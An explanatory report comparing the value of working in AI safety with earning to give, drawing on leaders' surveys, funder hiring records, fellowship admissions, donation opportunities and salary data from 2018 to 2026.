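80,000 Hours recommended against relying on the figures when choosing a career. It thought mistakes were likely, and even if there were none, it did not know how much each of the other explanations contributed.

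The figures were most relevant to recent hires who might quit to donate to their own employer, and 80,000 Hours thought they suggested that those people should stay. They were next most relevant to people with a job offer who were thinking of donating to the same organisation instead. If the figure was high, those people should at least consider donating to a group that was shorter of money. Everyone else could learn little from the figures. The organisations had only about 20 to 40 openings a year between them and accepted fewer than 10% of applicants, so 80,000 Hours advised people to apply if it took little effort and to keep a good backup plan.

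80,000 Hours also regretted how it had used the phrase "talent constrained". It defined the phrase more strictly, to mean that someone who could take a reasonably important job at an organisation would typically contribute more by doing so than by earning to give, but many readers thought it meant that any talented person could help. 80,000 Hours now recommended naming the missing skills instead. For AI safety, it listed machine-learning researchers who could open up new lines of work, people who could run a small nonprofit or academic institute, researchers who could clarify confused questions of strategy, and policy experts who could get influential government jobs. It still advised anyone who might fill one of these gaps to try that before earning to give, and recommended earning to give as a high-impact option for people whose skills did not match.

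### The 2019 survey

80,000 Hours had planned to ask different questions in the next survey, or to interview fewer leaders in more depth. *EA Leaders Forum* (Gertler, 2019) reports the results of a survey that 33 of the 56 people invited completed in summer 2019. The Centre for Effective Altruism, which ran the leaders' meeting, compiled the survey with 80,000 Hours. The published results don't include discount rates or exchange rates between donations and staff.

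Leaders again rated their shortages of talent and funding, and the scores had hardly changed. When asked what else held them back, they most often mentioned a lack of people to manage and train newcomers. One said their organisation could hire more researchers if it could supervise them better, a problem that neither another donation nor another junior applicant would solve directly. Operations staff, the most common need in 2018, had fallen to sixth place, so someone who had spent that year retraining for an operations job would have found their skills less scarce than the earlier survey suggested.

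## Later surveys and expert estimates, 2021 to 2026

Since 2019, nobody has publicly repeated the question that asked about losing a colleague for three years. The exchange rates published since then come from one person's judgement, a fund's answers to a reader, a blogger's poll and a survey of leaders that used new wording.

### One man's preferences in 2021

In July 2021, Benjamin Todd gave his own estimates of the value of an extra worker compared with an extra donor in 80,000 Hours' *Is effective altruism growing*. They covered groups that build the effective altruism movement and longtermist causes, which aim to protect the long-term future and include AI safety. For supporting roles, such as research assistant, operations specialist or machine-learning engineer, he would typically prefer one more person to one more donor giving $400,000 to $4 million a year. For people who could run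 large projects, think of new ways to spend money or judge grants, the donor would have to give more than $3 million a year, and often more than $10 million.

Todd said the figures varied hugely with how well the person fitted the role. 80,000 Hours asked readers to treat the whole article more like notes from a podcast than careful research.

He illustrated the funding overhang with numbers he called semi-made-up. In his example, effective altruist donors had $10 billion in 2015 and the movement had 2,500 people. The donors would employ 30% of them at $100,000 each, for a total of $75 million a year. A $10 billion fund can pay out about 2% a year forever, or $200 million, which leaves $125 million a year with nobody to spend it on. With $50 billion and 7,500 people in 2021, salaries would total $225 million a year, the payout would be $1 billion and the surplus would be $775 million.

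The surplus depends heavily on share prices. If the capital halves, as it did in the 2022 crash, the surplus in this example falls by almost two thirds, to $275 million. Todd had warned that a crash in technology shares and cryptocurrency was fairly likely, but he still expected the overhang to last at least five years.

The $400,000 also applies only to someone who gets the job and suits it. In the same article, Todd guessed that the work of an average engaged member of the movement was worth $50,000 to $500,000 a year, an eighth as much, and that a few outstanding people accounted for most of that value. He estimated that employers advertised about 240 supporting roles a year, while about 1,000 people early in their careers were looking for one. If each had an equal chance, about one in four, the $400,000 would be worth only about $100,000 a year to an applicant. Ben can donate $150,000,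 so he should not quit his job for that chance.

Todd still recommended earning to give to some people, including those with very high earnings or no other role that suited them. He also thought medium-sized donors could find projects that the largest funders would miss. But the dollar figures spread more widely than these qualifications. In 2023 a reader cited the range for supporting roles as an argument against earning to give for most people, and others pointed out that the range assumed an overhang. Another reader doubted that any employee was worth $10 million a year. One reply was that the figure made sense for a funder that could not find enough good projects to give away as much as it wanted, since slightly better decisions about so much money would be worth a lot.

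### The Long-Term Future Fund's answer in 2023

In 2023 the managers of the Long-Term Future Fund took questions from the public. One reader asked how much extra money in 2028 would be better for the field than one more full-time AI safety researcher starting immediately. This compares work now with money in five years, so it is relevant to someone considering saving first and donating later.

One manager estimated the value of such a researcher from the cost of funding one. The weakest researcher worth funding costs about $100,000 a year. At a discount rate of 10%, funding her forever is equivalent to a single payment of $1 million in 2023 (100,000 ÷ 0.1), which would grow to $1.6 million by 2028 (1 million × 1.1⁵). Someone about as good as her would therefore be worth $1–2 million in 2028. The manager thought a decent number of people would be worth ten times as much, and a very few a hundred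 times as much. Another respondent's "wild guess" was $500,000 to $10 million, with 90% confidence.

The manager acknowledged that nobody works forever. The same method would give about $1 million in 2028 if AI made the researcher's work redundant after ten years, and about $600,000 if that happened after five.

The estimate also leaves out her salary. If the weakest researcher worth funding costs $100,000 a year and produces work worth $100,000, the field gains almost nothing by employing her. The manager noted this but thought very few people were so close to the line. For someone who is, even a modest donation from an ordinary job does more good than taking a grant. Applicants near the fund's usual margin give some idea of who that might be. The manager described them as students or recent graduates of leading universities who want six to twelve months' pay for a project that a mentor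 likes but the fund does not find compelling. A researcher worth funding indefinitely would need a somewhat stronger record.

The fund was then short of money and turning such applicants away. The manager assumed that AI safety would still have one major donor in 2028, and warned that new billionaires could make money much less valuable by then. The wealth that has since built up at Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation makes that assumption look wrong, so the same method would now give a higher figure.

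### A price for one more researcher

In 2024 the blogger Scott Alexander asked readers with experience in AI alignment, and especially in grantmaking, how they would trade off things a donor could fund. He received 61 replies and discarded 11, mostly because the respondents failed a question testing whether they understood the instructions.

Because a dollar means different things to people who manage very different amounts, Alexander used as his unit one extra technical researcher graduating from a programme like MATS, which pairs aspiring alignment researchers with mentors. Respondents compared this with giving $1 million to a smart grantmaker who shared their values. The median answer implied that $1 million was worth eight researchers, or $125,000 each. Alexander rounded this to $100,000 and recommended using the results only as a very rough starting point. Answers varied widely, but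 separating technical from policy people or giving more weight to experienced respondents made little difference.

According to one reader, respondents were also indifferent between $8.1 million, 13 technical AI academics, 32.5 people making good explanatory videos, and a modest improvement in American AI policy. That values an academic at about $620,000 and a video-maker at about $250,000. The reader thought $8.1 million was far too low for the policy improvement, because the US government can make binding rules for all the leading AI companies. Someone else replied that the best AI think tanks were asking for grants of $2–5 million and seemed influential, so $8 million might buy that much improvement.

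A commenter involved in running MATS noted that $100,000 was four to five times the programme's cost of adding a place. At $20,000 to $25,000 a place, Ben's $150,000 would pay for at least six new researchers every year, whereas by becoming a researcher himself he would add only one.

Others thought this too generous because most participants have already spent dozens or hundreds of hours studying the subject, often with help that somebody else paid for. An extra place would also probably go to a weaker applicant than the typical one. The commenter replied that mentors choose by their own criteria and rarely compete for the same people, and that an extra place sometimes lets the programme take on another mentor. On this view, the last participant is worth at least 80% as much as the typical one.

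Six new researchers also need jobs, salaries and managers. If the existing groups are full, a donor who pays for training increases the number of applicants. The $125,000 figure is far below the $2.5 million that the median leader put on a technical researcher in 2018, partly because those leaders were valuing someone who could get a job at OpenAI, DeepMind or MIRI, which a new MATS graduate might never do.

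### The 2024 leaders' survey

The leaders' meeting that produced the earlier surveys has been called the Meta Coordination Forum since 2022. According to EA Forum's *Meta Coordination Forum*, the organisers have surveyed attendees every time but published only some of the results. *Meta Coordination Forum 2024* (2024) describes 39 leaders of organisations and projects that build the effective altruism community, 25 of whom answered the Rethink Priorities survey used in the earlier worked case.

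That case used the survey's questions about settling for a second choice and about leaving a post empty. Comparing each person's two answers shows how good they thought their second choices were. The median respondent wanted about five times as much money to leave a junior post empty as to settle for their second choice, and four times as much for a senior post. This implies that the second choice was worth about 80% as much as the first in a junior post and 75% in a senior one, more than the two thirds that the averages imply. But the median value of a junior second choice was only $95,000, which Rethink Priorities thought might barely cover the cost of hiring. If so, employers would often do better to leave a junior post open than to hire their second choice, and a first choice who turns the job down may not be replaced.

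The third question was how much money a major funder would have to receive to be worth as much as one person joining the effective altruism community, if that person had the same potential lifetime impact as the respondent's typical hire. The averages were $2,037,500 for a junior hire and $7,308,333 for a senior one. The median respondent thought that a typical hire would do about five times as much good for the community over a lifetime as for the organisation now hiring them. Rethink Priorities inferred that a project able to recruit one such junior person a year would justify a budget of $2 million.

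Spreading these lifetime sums over a career makes them comparable with annual donations. At the 16% discount rate that leaders gave in 2018, $2,037,500 is worth as much as donating about $330,000 a year for 40 years. At 5%, it is worth about $120,000 a year. Ben's $150,000 falls between the two, so taking a junior job looks better at 16% and continuing to earn looks better at 5%. As in 2018, the sum may also reflect doubts about how much good another dollar would do at a large funder.

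Rethink Priorities gave respondents 30 minutes for the whole survey, and some found the questions about hires particularly hard to understand. Two respondents wrote afterwards that they had felt rushed, and one would have preferred to discuss the values of hires in working groups. A researcher replied for Rethink Priorities that differently worded questions had for years produced high values. The researcher suspected that if the values were misleading, it was more because people gave the answers they thought they should give than because they were confused.

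These leaders did not speak for AI safety organisations in particular. On average, they said the movement should put 26.8% of its resources into AI. The survey also went to a wider set of organisations, but only seven people from those replied. Only five of them put values on hires, and their figures were no lower than the first group's.

### Surveys that set no price

*Meta Coordination Forum 2023* lists surveys of 41 invitees, 36 members of the wider community, and AI safety experts. The surveys covered priorities, mistakes and relations between AI safety and effective altruism, but the published results contain no exchange rates. Justen, Base and Li sent the expert survey to 54 people and received 19 replies. The experts ranked information security specialists first among the groups the field most needed to reach, followed by academics in machine learning or computer science and promising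 doctoral students in machine learning. Those working on governance ranked current policymakers second.

Experts disagreed about funding. One listed too much funding among the things going badly in AI safety, in the same year that the Long-Term Future Fund was turning people away. Both could be true if large funders had more money than they could spend on good projects while individuals seeking small grants went without.

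The EA Forum lists several memos from the 2025 leaders' meeting but no survey results. In February 2026, 59 attendees of a summit on existential risk answered questions about timelines and priorities, but not about exchange rates. The organisers reported that attendees broadly agreed in their memos that the field was short of talent rather than funding. One respondent thought it much more important to recruit experienced people who could start and lead organisations than to train more juniors. A critic argued that the organisers had invited people who already agreed with each other, and that these people represented perhaps 30% of thinking about AI safety.

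The only new dollar figure from 2026 is Hazem's $5.1 million a year, which counts donations to GiveWell's charities, not to AI safety groups.

### The figures side by side

| Year | Comparison | Period | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | A person in a supporting role or another donor | Per year | Benjamin Todd | $400,000–$4 million |
| 2021 | A person in a leadership role or another donor | Per year | Benjamin Todd | Over $3 million, often over $10 million |
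| 2021 | The work of an average engaged member of the movement | Per year | Benjamin Todd | $50,000–$500,000 |
| 2023 | A researcher starting now or money in 2028 | Whole career | A manager of the Long-Term Future Fund | $1–2 million for a researcher just worth funding |
| 2023 | The same | Whole career | A second reply | $500,000–$10 million |
| 2024 | One more graduate of a programme like MATS or money for a good grantmaker | Not stated | 50 people with experience in alignment | Median $125,000 |
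| 2024 | First choice or second choice | Not stated | Leaders of effective altruism groups | Junior: mean $88,737, median $50,000. Senior: mean $455,278, median $225,000 |
| 2024 | First choice or an empty post | Not stated | The same | Junior: mean $272,222. Senior: mean $1,450,000 |
| 2024 | A person joining the community or money for a major funder | Lifetime | The same | Junior: mean $2,037,500. Senior: mean $7,308,333 |
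| 2026 | A new researcher or donations to GiveWell's charities | Per year | Hazem's model | $5.1 million |

### Why the figures changed

A quick comparison suggests that staff have become much less valuable. In 2018 leaders wanted an average of $7.4 million to make up for losing a senior colleague and $1.05 million for a junior one. By 2024 the average for an empty post was about a fifth as high for senior posts and a quarter as high for junior ones.

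#### Wording

The 2018 question was about an existing colleague being unable to do any useful work for three years. The 2024 question was about a post being left empty for an unspecified period, and the candidate could still work elsewhere. Rethink Priorities warned that these differences made the surveys hard to compare.

Different time periods could explain most of the gap for junior staff. If the 2024 respondents had one year in mind, their $272,222 is close to the 2018 figure of $350,000 a year ($1.05 million over three years). For senior staff, a gap would remain between $1.45 million in 2024 and about $2.5 million a year in 2018.

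In 2024, the same group of leaders, in the same half hour, valued a junior hire at $88,737 on one question and $2,037,500 on another, 23 times as much. For senior hires the ratio was 16. The two questions were about different things, so the ratios don't measure confusion. But a change of question can make a much bigger difference than a fall by a factor of four or five between surveys.

#### Respondents

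The mix of respondents also changed. In 2018, 11 of the 37 respondents worked at AI organisations or Open Philanthropy. The 2024 meeting focused on communications and fundraising, and its organisers invited some people for their expertise in those subjects. The 2024 respondents rated outreach to rich individuals at 7.5 times the value of outreach to undergraduates at leading universities. Rethink Priorities thought the guest list might have influenced this result.

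In 2023 and 2024, attendees answered the same question about how far they agreed that the movement should promote AI safety more than its other ideas. Agreement fell by more than one point on a seven-point scale, but Rethink Priorities said this might reflect different invitees rather than leaders changing their minds.

One person's answer can also raise or lower an average a lot. The published averages for senior hires are consistent with 18 people having answered. In a group that size, a single answer of $10 million would account for about $560,000 of the $1.45 million average, more than a third.

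#### Funding

If funding determined the exchange rate, the rate would have been high in 2021, when donors had more money than they could spend, lower in 2023 and 2024 after the crash, and higher again now. The estimates fit the fall after 2021. The bottom of Todd's range for supporting roles was $400,000 a year, while the 2024 average for a junior post comes to about $91,000 a year if the hire stays for three years. But the first figure is one person's preference for someone who suits the role, and the second is an average from a group of leaders describing typical hires, so the comparison is weak evidence of how much the rate changed.

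Funding cannot fully explain the high values either. In 2024, organisations estimated how large a one-year grant they could absorb before extra spending became less than half as cost-effective, and the median was $5 million. These organisations still had good uses for money, yet their leaders valued a senior hire at $1.45 million on average.

Nobody has published a comparable survey since funding began its steep rise in 2025, so the effect of the new money can only be estimated. If the value of a dollar fell in proportion as AI safety funding grew from $540 million to $1.8 billion, work worth $150,000 a year in 2025 would be worth about $500,000 in 2026. If it fell at the gentler rate that leaders guessed in 2017, the figure would be about $230,000. Both figures are more than Ben can donate, but they apply to him only if his work was worth $150,000 in 2025.

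### What a repeatable question would need

To measure change, a survey has to keep the same wording each time and settle the points that earlier questions left open. Leaders of AI safety organisations could answer a question such as "Suppose your most recent research hire could not work on AI safety for the next year, and you kept her salary. How much money, given today to any AI safety groups you choose, would make up for the loss?" This wording fixes the period, accounts for the salary and keeps the wealth of a leader's own organisation from affecting the answer. Leaders would then answer the same question about the runner-up for the post, since the difference between the two answers is closer to what an applicant adds.

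It would help to ask for the same value in two ways, in separate parts of the survey, as one 2024 respondent suggested. Leaders could then reconsider inconsistent answers. The results should include the median and the number of answers for each type of role, because an operations manager learns little from an average dominated by research directors.

In 2024 the highest answer to each question was typically 100 to 1,000 times the lowest. With that much spread and 18 respondents per survey, the typical answer could also differ by a factor of nearly three between two surveys through chance alone. To detect a doubling reliably, the organisers would need about 80 new respondents for each survey, which is a lot for a field with only about a thousand full-time workers.

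Asking the same people every year would require far fewer respondents. If leaders' figures had a correlation of 0.8 from one year to the next, about 17 respondents would be enough. The correlation is a guess, and people who remember last year's answer may repeat it.

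## Hiring and grantmaking records: unfilled jobs and unspent money

Leaders can name a high figure in a survey without giving anything up, so their vacancies and grants are a better guide to what they lack. In 2026, the largest funder in the field reported that it had more money than its staff could give away.

### Coefficient's vacancies

In spring 2026 Coefficient advertised for at least ten grantmakers and senior generalists to work on AI and biosecurity. It said in the hiring notice that the biggest constraint was people, not funding. Luke Muehlhauser, a managing director there, wrote in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that a new AI grantmaker would probably move more than $30 million in the first year, and perhaps more than $100 million. He said Coefficient routinely ended hiring rounds with fewer people than planned, because it often hired nobody when a strong candidate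 turned it down. The money that person would have handled usually went unspent for another year.

This makes p in the break-even formula low, so a person who takes the job can claim credit for most of what she adds.

Muehlhauser was recruiting, so he had reason to make the job sound important, but Coefficient Giving has also acted as if it were short of staff. It has advertised for several recruiters and pays $5,000 for a referral that leads to a hire. *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* (Hazell, 2026) says it also paused its open call for AI governance proposals, partly to free staff for other grantmaking. Its technical safety team tripled in size in about a year, and the team's grants rose from $40 million in 2024 to over $140 million in 2025. The team thought its grants did about as much good per dollar as before, which suggests it had not been running out of good projects at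 $40 million, though it was judging its own work.

Hazell guesses that only 30 to 60 people in the world investigate and recommend AI safety grants, an estimate that took him 20 minutes. If funders give the $1.8 billion they expect to in 2026, each of them will handle $30–60 million on average. While he worked at Coefficient, he regularly saw it reject proposals that were plausibly good enough, or leave them in a queue, mostly because nobody had time to evaluate them.

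### Alexander's objection

Scott Alexander replied to Muehlhauser that five organisations could each put another $10 million to good use: METR; MATS; Palisade and Apollo, which both study dangerous behaviour in AI models; and Tarbell, which supports journalists who cover AI. The Survival and Flourishing Fund hires temporary grantmakers, sometimes including Alexander, to investigate for a month or two and then give millions to groups like these. He argued that Coefficient could do the same if this works, and that the fund is doing harm and should stop if it doesn't.

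Muehlhauser gave four reasons why a group that Coefficient rates highly might still have room for more money:

- It wants to depend less on Coefficient, and money from anyone else is scarcer.
- It could do some good with the money, but less per dollar than Coefficient requires.
- It found new uses for money soon after its last grant, and Coefficient cannot reassess every grantee every few months.
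- It is waiting for Coefficient to consider a larger grant, and nobody has time.

More grantmakers would help in the last two cases. A group that wants independence needs other donors, and a group that falls below Coefficient's standard needs a donor with a different one. Muehlhauser added that the Survival and Flourishing Fund mostly responds to applications, whereas his new staff would spend much of their time working out what the field lacks and finding founders to supply it. This work, called active grantmaking, takes far more staff time per dollar.

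Alexander and Muehlhauser can both be right. Suppose one of the five groups would do 3 units of good with another $1 million, but with more staff Coefficient could find a project next year that would do 5 units with the same money. Giving the money now would do good, as Alexander says, but waiting would do more. At the 16% discount rate that leaders gave in 2018, next year's 5 units are worth 4.3 today. Coefficient should fund the group now only if its discount rate is above 67% (5 ÷ 3 ≈ 1.67).

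A rate that high is reasonable for someone who expects AI to transform the world within two or three years. Muehlhauser cites the speed of AI progress as a reason to hire quickly, but it is also a reason to accept lower standards in the meantime. One person in the discussion thought funders were already investigating grants less rigorously than a year earlier.

### Money moved and value added

If a grantmaker moves $30 million that would otherwise have waited a year, she adds about $4.1 million of value at a 16% discount rate (30 − 30 ÷ 1.16). Coefficient's hiring notice gives an average of over $10 million moved per grantmaker, which by the same calculation is worth about $1.4 million. These figures assume that she chooses grants as well as someone would have a year later. She also shares the credit with the founders and staff who do the work. Some grants do harm, and 80,000 Hours has heard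 from grantmakers who regret funding advocacy that provoked a political backlash, or poor research that discredited a promising approach.

Even $1.4 million is about nine times the $150,000 that Ben can donate, so a person who could do this job well should probably take it. The case for taking it is weaker if active grantmaking seldom works. One commenter argued that when money is plentiful and strong applicants are few, another grantmaker is useful only if she can create good projects, and that nobody had published evidence of how often this succeeds. Without that evidence, some grantmakers might do more good by running projects themselves.

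Another reader compared about 1,400 people working in AI safety with about 50 grantmakers, or about 28 workers per grantmaker. Many of those workers are at companies and need no grant. A Coefficient grantmaker replied that the relevant number is how many people could work in the field if someone funded them. Hazell quotes Mendel as saying that he spends most of his time trying to get better proposals. In *Three positive updates I made about technical grantmaking at Coefficient Giving*, Mendel also rejects the idea that the job is mainly sorting through proposals.

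The published successes are impressive but hand-picked. In 2019 Coefficient gave $250,000 to a student side project that became MATS, whose first cohort had five fellows. Hazell says many of the best examples are too sensitive to publish, so outsiders cannot compare the successes with the failures.

### Applicants and rejections

Coefficient extended the deadline for its spring round because it had received too few applications. It eventually received over 1,500, according to a rejection email that an applicant posted, or more than 150 for each of the ten jobs. The applicant concluded that there was no real shortage.

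The email suggests a different explanation. The candidates who stood out already knew AI safety, biosecurity or a related field, proposed good projects to fund, and reasoned well about uncertainty in a short assignment. Muehlhauser said that he had hired several people during or straight after university who were soon directing a lot of money, but that he could take on only a limited number of junior staff without more experienced managers. When a reader asked why Coefficient did not hire its runners-up, he said that it sometimes did, but that many fell below its standard and managers' time was scarce. Other readers suggested that it hire more managers or lower the standard, since hiring a slightly weaker grantmaker might still be better than leaving millions of dollars unspent.

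If Ben had the average applicant's one-in-150 chance of being hired, and the job were worth $4.1 million a year more than the alternative, applying would be worth about $27,000 for each year he stayed. At $1.4 million, it would be worth about $9,000. Either figure justifies spending several evenings on an application, but he should not resign first.

#### Research fellowships

Fellowships are the usual way into technical research, and they reject most applicants. MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?* (2026) tracks the 2,203 applications for its summer programme. Mentors saw 804 of them and ranked 189 as people they might take. MATS made offers to 126 (5.7% of applications) and put the other 63 on a waiting list. About a quarter of the applicants had applied before, according to MATS's *B8 — Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* (2026), so adding up several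 rounds would count many people more than once.

A rejection is weak evidence of how well someone would have done. MATS (2026) found that, in three earlier cohorts, the information in applications explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings. A coding test helped predict who got in, but not how mentors rated them. The test may be more useful than this suggests, because mentors rate only the people MATS admits, who are all fairly strong. Someone who narrowly misses a place still has good reason to try again, and MATS says it routinely accepts people after several attempts.

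People who get in usually find work in the field. MATS reports that 75% of those who finished before 2026 now work in AI alignment, transparency or security. Anthropic has said over 40% of earlier participants in its own fellowship received a full-time offer, and Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week* gives a range of 25–50%. If future MATS fellows do as well as past ones, an average MATS applicant has about a one in 23 chance of getting a place and then a job in the field (0.057 × 0.75). This understates the chance that an applicant will ever work in AI safety, since many apply to several programmes and some find work without one.

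Competition for places is growing. *AI safety undervalues founders*, whose author helps to run MATS, reports that applications to MATS were rising by a factor of 1.8 a year and the number of working researchers by a factor of 1.25. If both trends lasted two years, the number of applicants per working researcher would about double. Someone who can start an organisation and manage its staff would then be worth much more than another applicant, and so would a donor if a lack of money is stopping the organisation from growing.

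Funders may also underestimate how many good proposals exist. When Coefficient Giving invited proposals to help people move into high-impact careers, mostly outside AI safety, it thought there was a 25% chance of more than 40 applications. It received almost 500 and made 28 grants, far more than it had expected to make.

### What a small donation buys

Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) urged other donors to enter the field, partly to support work that Coefficient's main donor, the foundation Good Ventures, does not fund. Coefficient has estimated that the opportunities it recommends to outside donors are typically two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal dollar in AI safety. If Ben could match that, his $150,000 would do as much good as $300,000 to $750,000 from Good Ventures. His direct work is worth $300,000, so earning to give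 would be at least as good. However, Coefficient wants more funders, which may bias its estimate, and Ben may not choose as well as its staff.

#### Independence from the main funder

Benjamin Todd wrote in January 2025 that Good Ventures provided over half of the philanthropic money in AI safety and about 80% of many groups' budgets. If a group won't take more than 80% of its budget from one funder, and Coefficient is willing to give it more, each dollar from someone else lets the group accept another $4 from Coefficient. Ben's $150,000 could then bring in $600,000 more. If the group has no such limit, or Coefficient has given all it wants to, his donation brings in no extra money.

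Todd also listed work that Good Ventures had stopped funding, including many Republican-leaning and non-American think tanks, research on whether AI systems might be sentient, and groups connected with LessWrong. A small donor who values this work faces much less competition from other funders.

Even groups that Coefficient endorses can run short of money. Forethought, which researches how society should handle superintelligent AI, had endorsements from Coefficient and Longview when it published its *2025 Fundraiser* (2025). It was impressed by its applicants but thought a lack of money might force it to hire too few of them. Its basic budget was $4.1 million for about 13 staff, and its larger one was $5.1 million for about 16. Either budget works out to about $320,000 per person, including overheads and programme spending, so Ben's donation would pay for a little under half of one person.

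#### Lobbying and elections

American law gives individual donors an advantage over private foundations in politics. Charities under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code can do only limited lobbying and cannot support candidates. Section 501(c)(4) groups can lobby without limit, but donors cannot deduct gifts to them. Private foundations such as Good Ventures face onerous rules when they fund these groups and cannot pay for election campaigns at all.

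The 2026 post *if you want us to win; choose advocacy instead* urges donors to switch to lobbying groups. It compares the $310,000 that the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm spent on lobbying in 2025 with the $105 million that 11 large technology companies spent. The comparison exaggerates the gap, because the companies lobby about much besides AI and the $310,000 comes from a single group.

In the post's tax calculation, a donor with an income of $5 million who gives a charity $1 million can deduct all but the first $25,000. At a 35% rate this saves $341,250, so the gift costs $658,750. Gifts to a lobbying group aren't deductible, so for the same cost the donor could give one only $658,750, and the group would have to do about 1.5 times as much good per dollar to match the charity. Anthropic matches employees' gifts only when they go to charities, so for someone with a three-for-one match,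 the lobbying group would have to do at least four times as much good per dollar.

Michael Dickens, the private donor who explained his preference for advocacy in *Where I Am Donating in 2025*, replied that the shortage affects all kinds of advocacy, including charities such as Palisade, because most large funders avoid it. Another reader pointed out that the post had missed several Coefficient policy grants of over $1 million. A third, with five or six years' lobbying experience, had seen only one or two suitable AI safety jobs in Britain in the previous six to 12 months. That is one person's experience, but it suggests that this part of the field may be shorter of money than of people.

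Lobbying groups' needs also differ. According to *AI policy 501(c)(4) recommendations for individual donors*, Americans for Responsible Innovation already had large grants from Coefficient, while the Secure AI Project wanted gifts of any size from individuals, because these would show that it had broad support. ControlAI, which campaigns to prevent human extinction from AI, accepts only gifts of $100,000 or more.

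Zach Stein-Perlman, who advises donors on AI policy, estimates that some gifts to politicians and political committees do five times as much good as gifts to the best lobbying groups, but he has not published a calculation. One argument for these gifts is that the law caps what each person can give a candidate, so a billionaire cannot replace a hundred small donors. Only American citizens and permanent residents can give, and the gifts are public, which can embarrass a candidate if the donor is unpopular. Some donors stay anonymous by giving to a 501(c)(4) group that passes the money on. Transformer criticised Public First Action for keeping its donors anonymous while sending at least $5.5 million to super PACs, which can spend unlimited amounts on elections.

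#### Early-stage projects

Checking and administering a $20,000 grant takes about as much effort as a $2 million one, so a funder with $1 billion to give and few staff has reason to neglect small grants. Ben can give $20,000 to a researcher he knows after a few conversations. But if a project is still looking for money, experienced funders may have already rejected it, and Ben may not know why.

### Eighteen proposals

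A company that sells AI forecasting tools examined 18 AI safety proposals that were publicly seeking money on 31 July 2026. For each, it chose a sign that outsiders were relying on the work, such as two government bodies citing it by the end of 2028. Its AI forecaster then estimated the chance of that outcome if a donor gave nothing, part of the request or all of it. The forecast for giving nothing accounts for the possibility that other donors fund the work, so the difference between the forecasts estimates what the gift itself adds. The table shows eight of the proposals.

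| Project | Request | Chance with no gift | Chance with the full request | Percentage points gained per $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Camp, a research training programme | $50,000 | 16% | 26% | 20 |
| Abram Demski's research on trust between AI systems | $144,000 | 22% | 33% | 7.6 |
| Thane Ruthenis's research on AI world-models | $200,000 | 21% | 34% | 6.5 |
| ControlAI | $1 million | 39% | 70% | 3.1 |
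| PauseAI US, a campaign group | $450,000 | 7% | 15% | 1.8 |
| Tarbell | $171,000 | 78% | 81% | 1.8 |
| Palisade | $1.13 million | 40% | 59% | 1.7 |
| Forethought | $2.9 million | 12% | 21% | 0.3 |

The 18 requests total $15.8 million, less than 1% of what funders expect to give in 2026. Such a small shortfall fits Alexander's complaint, though some of the projects may be below Coefficient's standard. The amounts requested support him less. Palisade and Tarbell, two of his five examples, asked for $1.13 million and $171,000, far less than $10 million each, although a public request may cover only part of what a group could use.

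Four of the five smallest requests had the highest gains in the chance of success per dollar. The exception, Tarbell, would probably succeed anyway. In 17 of the 18 cases, the first part of the money raised the chance by more per dollar than the rest. Ben could fill AI Safety Camp's request and give $50,000 each to Demski and Ruthenis, raising their chances by 10, 6 and 8 points respectively. Giving the same $150,000 to ControlAI would raise its chance by about 9 points, assuming the gain is proportional to the amount given.

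These are one company's forecasts of outcomes it chose itself, and nobody can check them until the end of 2028. The forecaster read public web pages and did not contact the applicants. The company also left out projects that did not suit its question, such as those meant to raise public awareness. Most importantly, the outcomes are not equally valuable. AI Safety Camp succeeds if recognised safety groups adopt two pieces of its participants' work, while PauseAI US succeeds if ten members of Congress sign a public letter. A donor who thinks the letter would do more than 11 times as much good as the adopted work should give to PauseAI US, despite the smaller gain per dollar.

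## Pay data: salaries and salary sacrifice

Low pay is at most part of the reason METR cannot fill its posts. In August 2026 the group was offering up to $503,000 a year, according to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese account of a Business Insider report. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, wanted her team of 35 to be many times larger. She said she could raise the money to expand but could not find the people.

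### Salaries in cash

METR's *Careers* describes its base salaries as "competitive with top AI labs". The table compares the pay in METR's job adverts, including *Member of Technical Staff, Research*, with pay elsewhere. Of the organisations in the table, only METR and 80,000 Hours work mainly on AI. AIM, which described its salaries in its *Public service announcement*, helps people start charities that tackle problems such as poverty and factory farming. The government figure is the salary of a grade of senior American official. UCSF's *NIH Salary Cap Changes Effective January 1, 2026* (2026) gives this figure because it also limits what health research grants can pay one person.

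| Employer | Job | Date | Cash salary |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Research scientist | 2024 | $158,000–$365,000 |
| METR | Research engineer | 2024 | $180,000–$420,000 |
| METR | Research lead | Late 2025 | $250,000–$450,000 |
| METR | Researcher | March 2026 | $250,000–$450,000, or more for exceptional people |
| 80,000 Hours | Advising, operations, video and web | May 2026 | $90,000–$253,000 |
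| AIM | Any full-time job in London | 2026 | £40,000–£90,000 |
| GiveWell | Chief executive | 2025 | $433,800 |
| US government | Executive Level II official | 2026 | $228,000 |

The bottom of METR's salary range for researchers rose by more than half in about two years and is now higher than the senior official's salary. Alexander Berger told Smith that government AI safety institutes have had trouble keeping staff. He did not mention pay, but it may help to explain the problem.

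Job adverts show what an employer offers, which may differ from what it pays. American charities also report the pay of their leaders and best-paid staff on a yearly tax return, Form 990. These returns often come out a year or more after the pay they report, so the figures may be out of date in a market where METR's lowest offer can rise by half in two years.

### Shares

METR pays about as much as the AI companies but has no shares to offer, according to its president, Chris Painter, as reported by 金融界. The shares can be worth far more than the salary. OpenAI's stock awards averaged $1.5 million per employee in 2025, according to Zero G Talent, a recruiter's blog. OpenAI has also paid retention bonuses as high as $1.5 million, according to *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*. At the extreme, Meta reportedly offered one researcher $250 million over four years. *Why Sky-High Pay for AI Researchers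 Is Bad for the Future of Science* (Sanders and Schneier, 2026) uses this example to argue that such sums tempt experts away from science.

Suppose a researcher could earn $350,000 in cash at either METR or OpenAI. If OpenAI also gave her the average stock award of $1.5 million, she would give up about 80% of her total pay by choosing METR (1.5 ÷ 1.85). The average probably overstates what a typical new recruit gets, because a few very large awards pull it up. Shares can also lose value before their owner can sell them.

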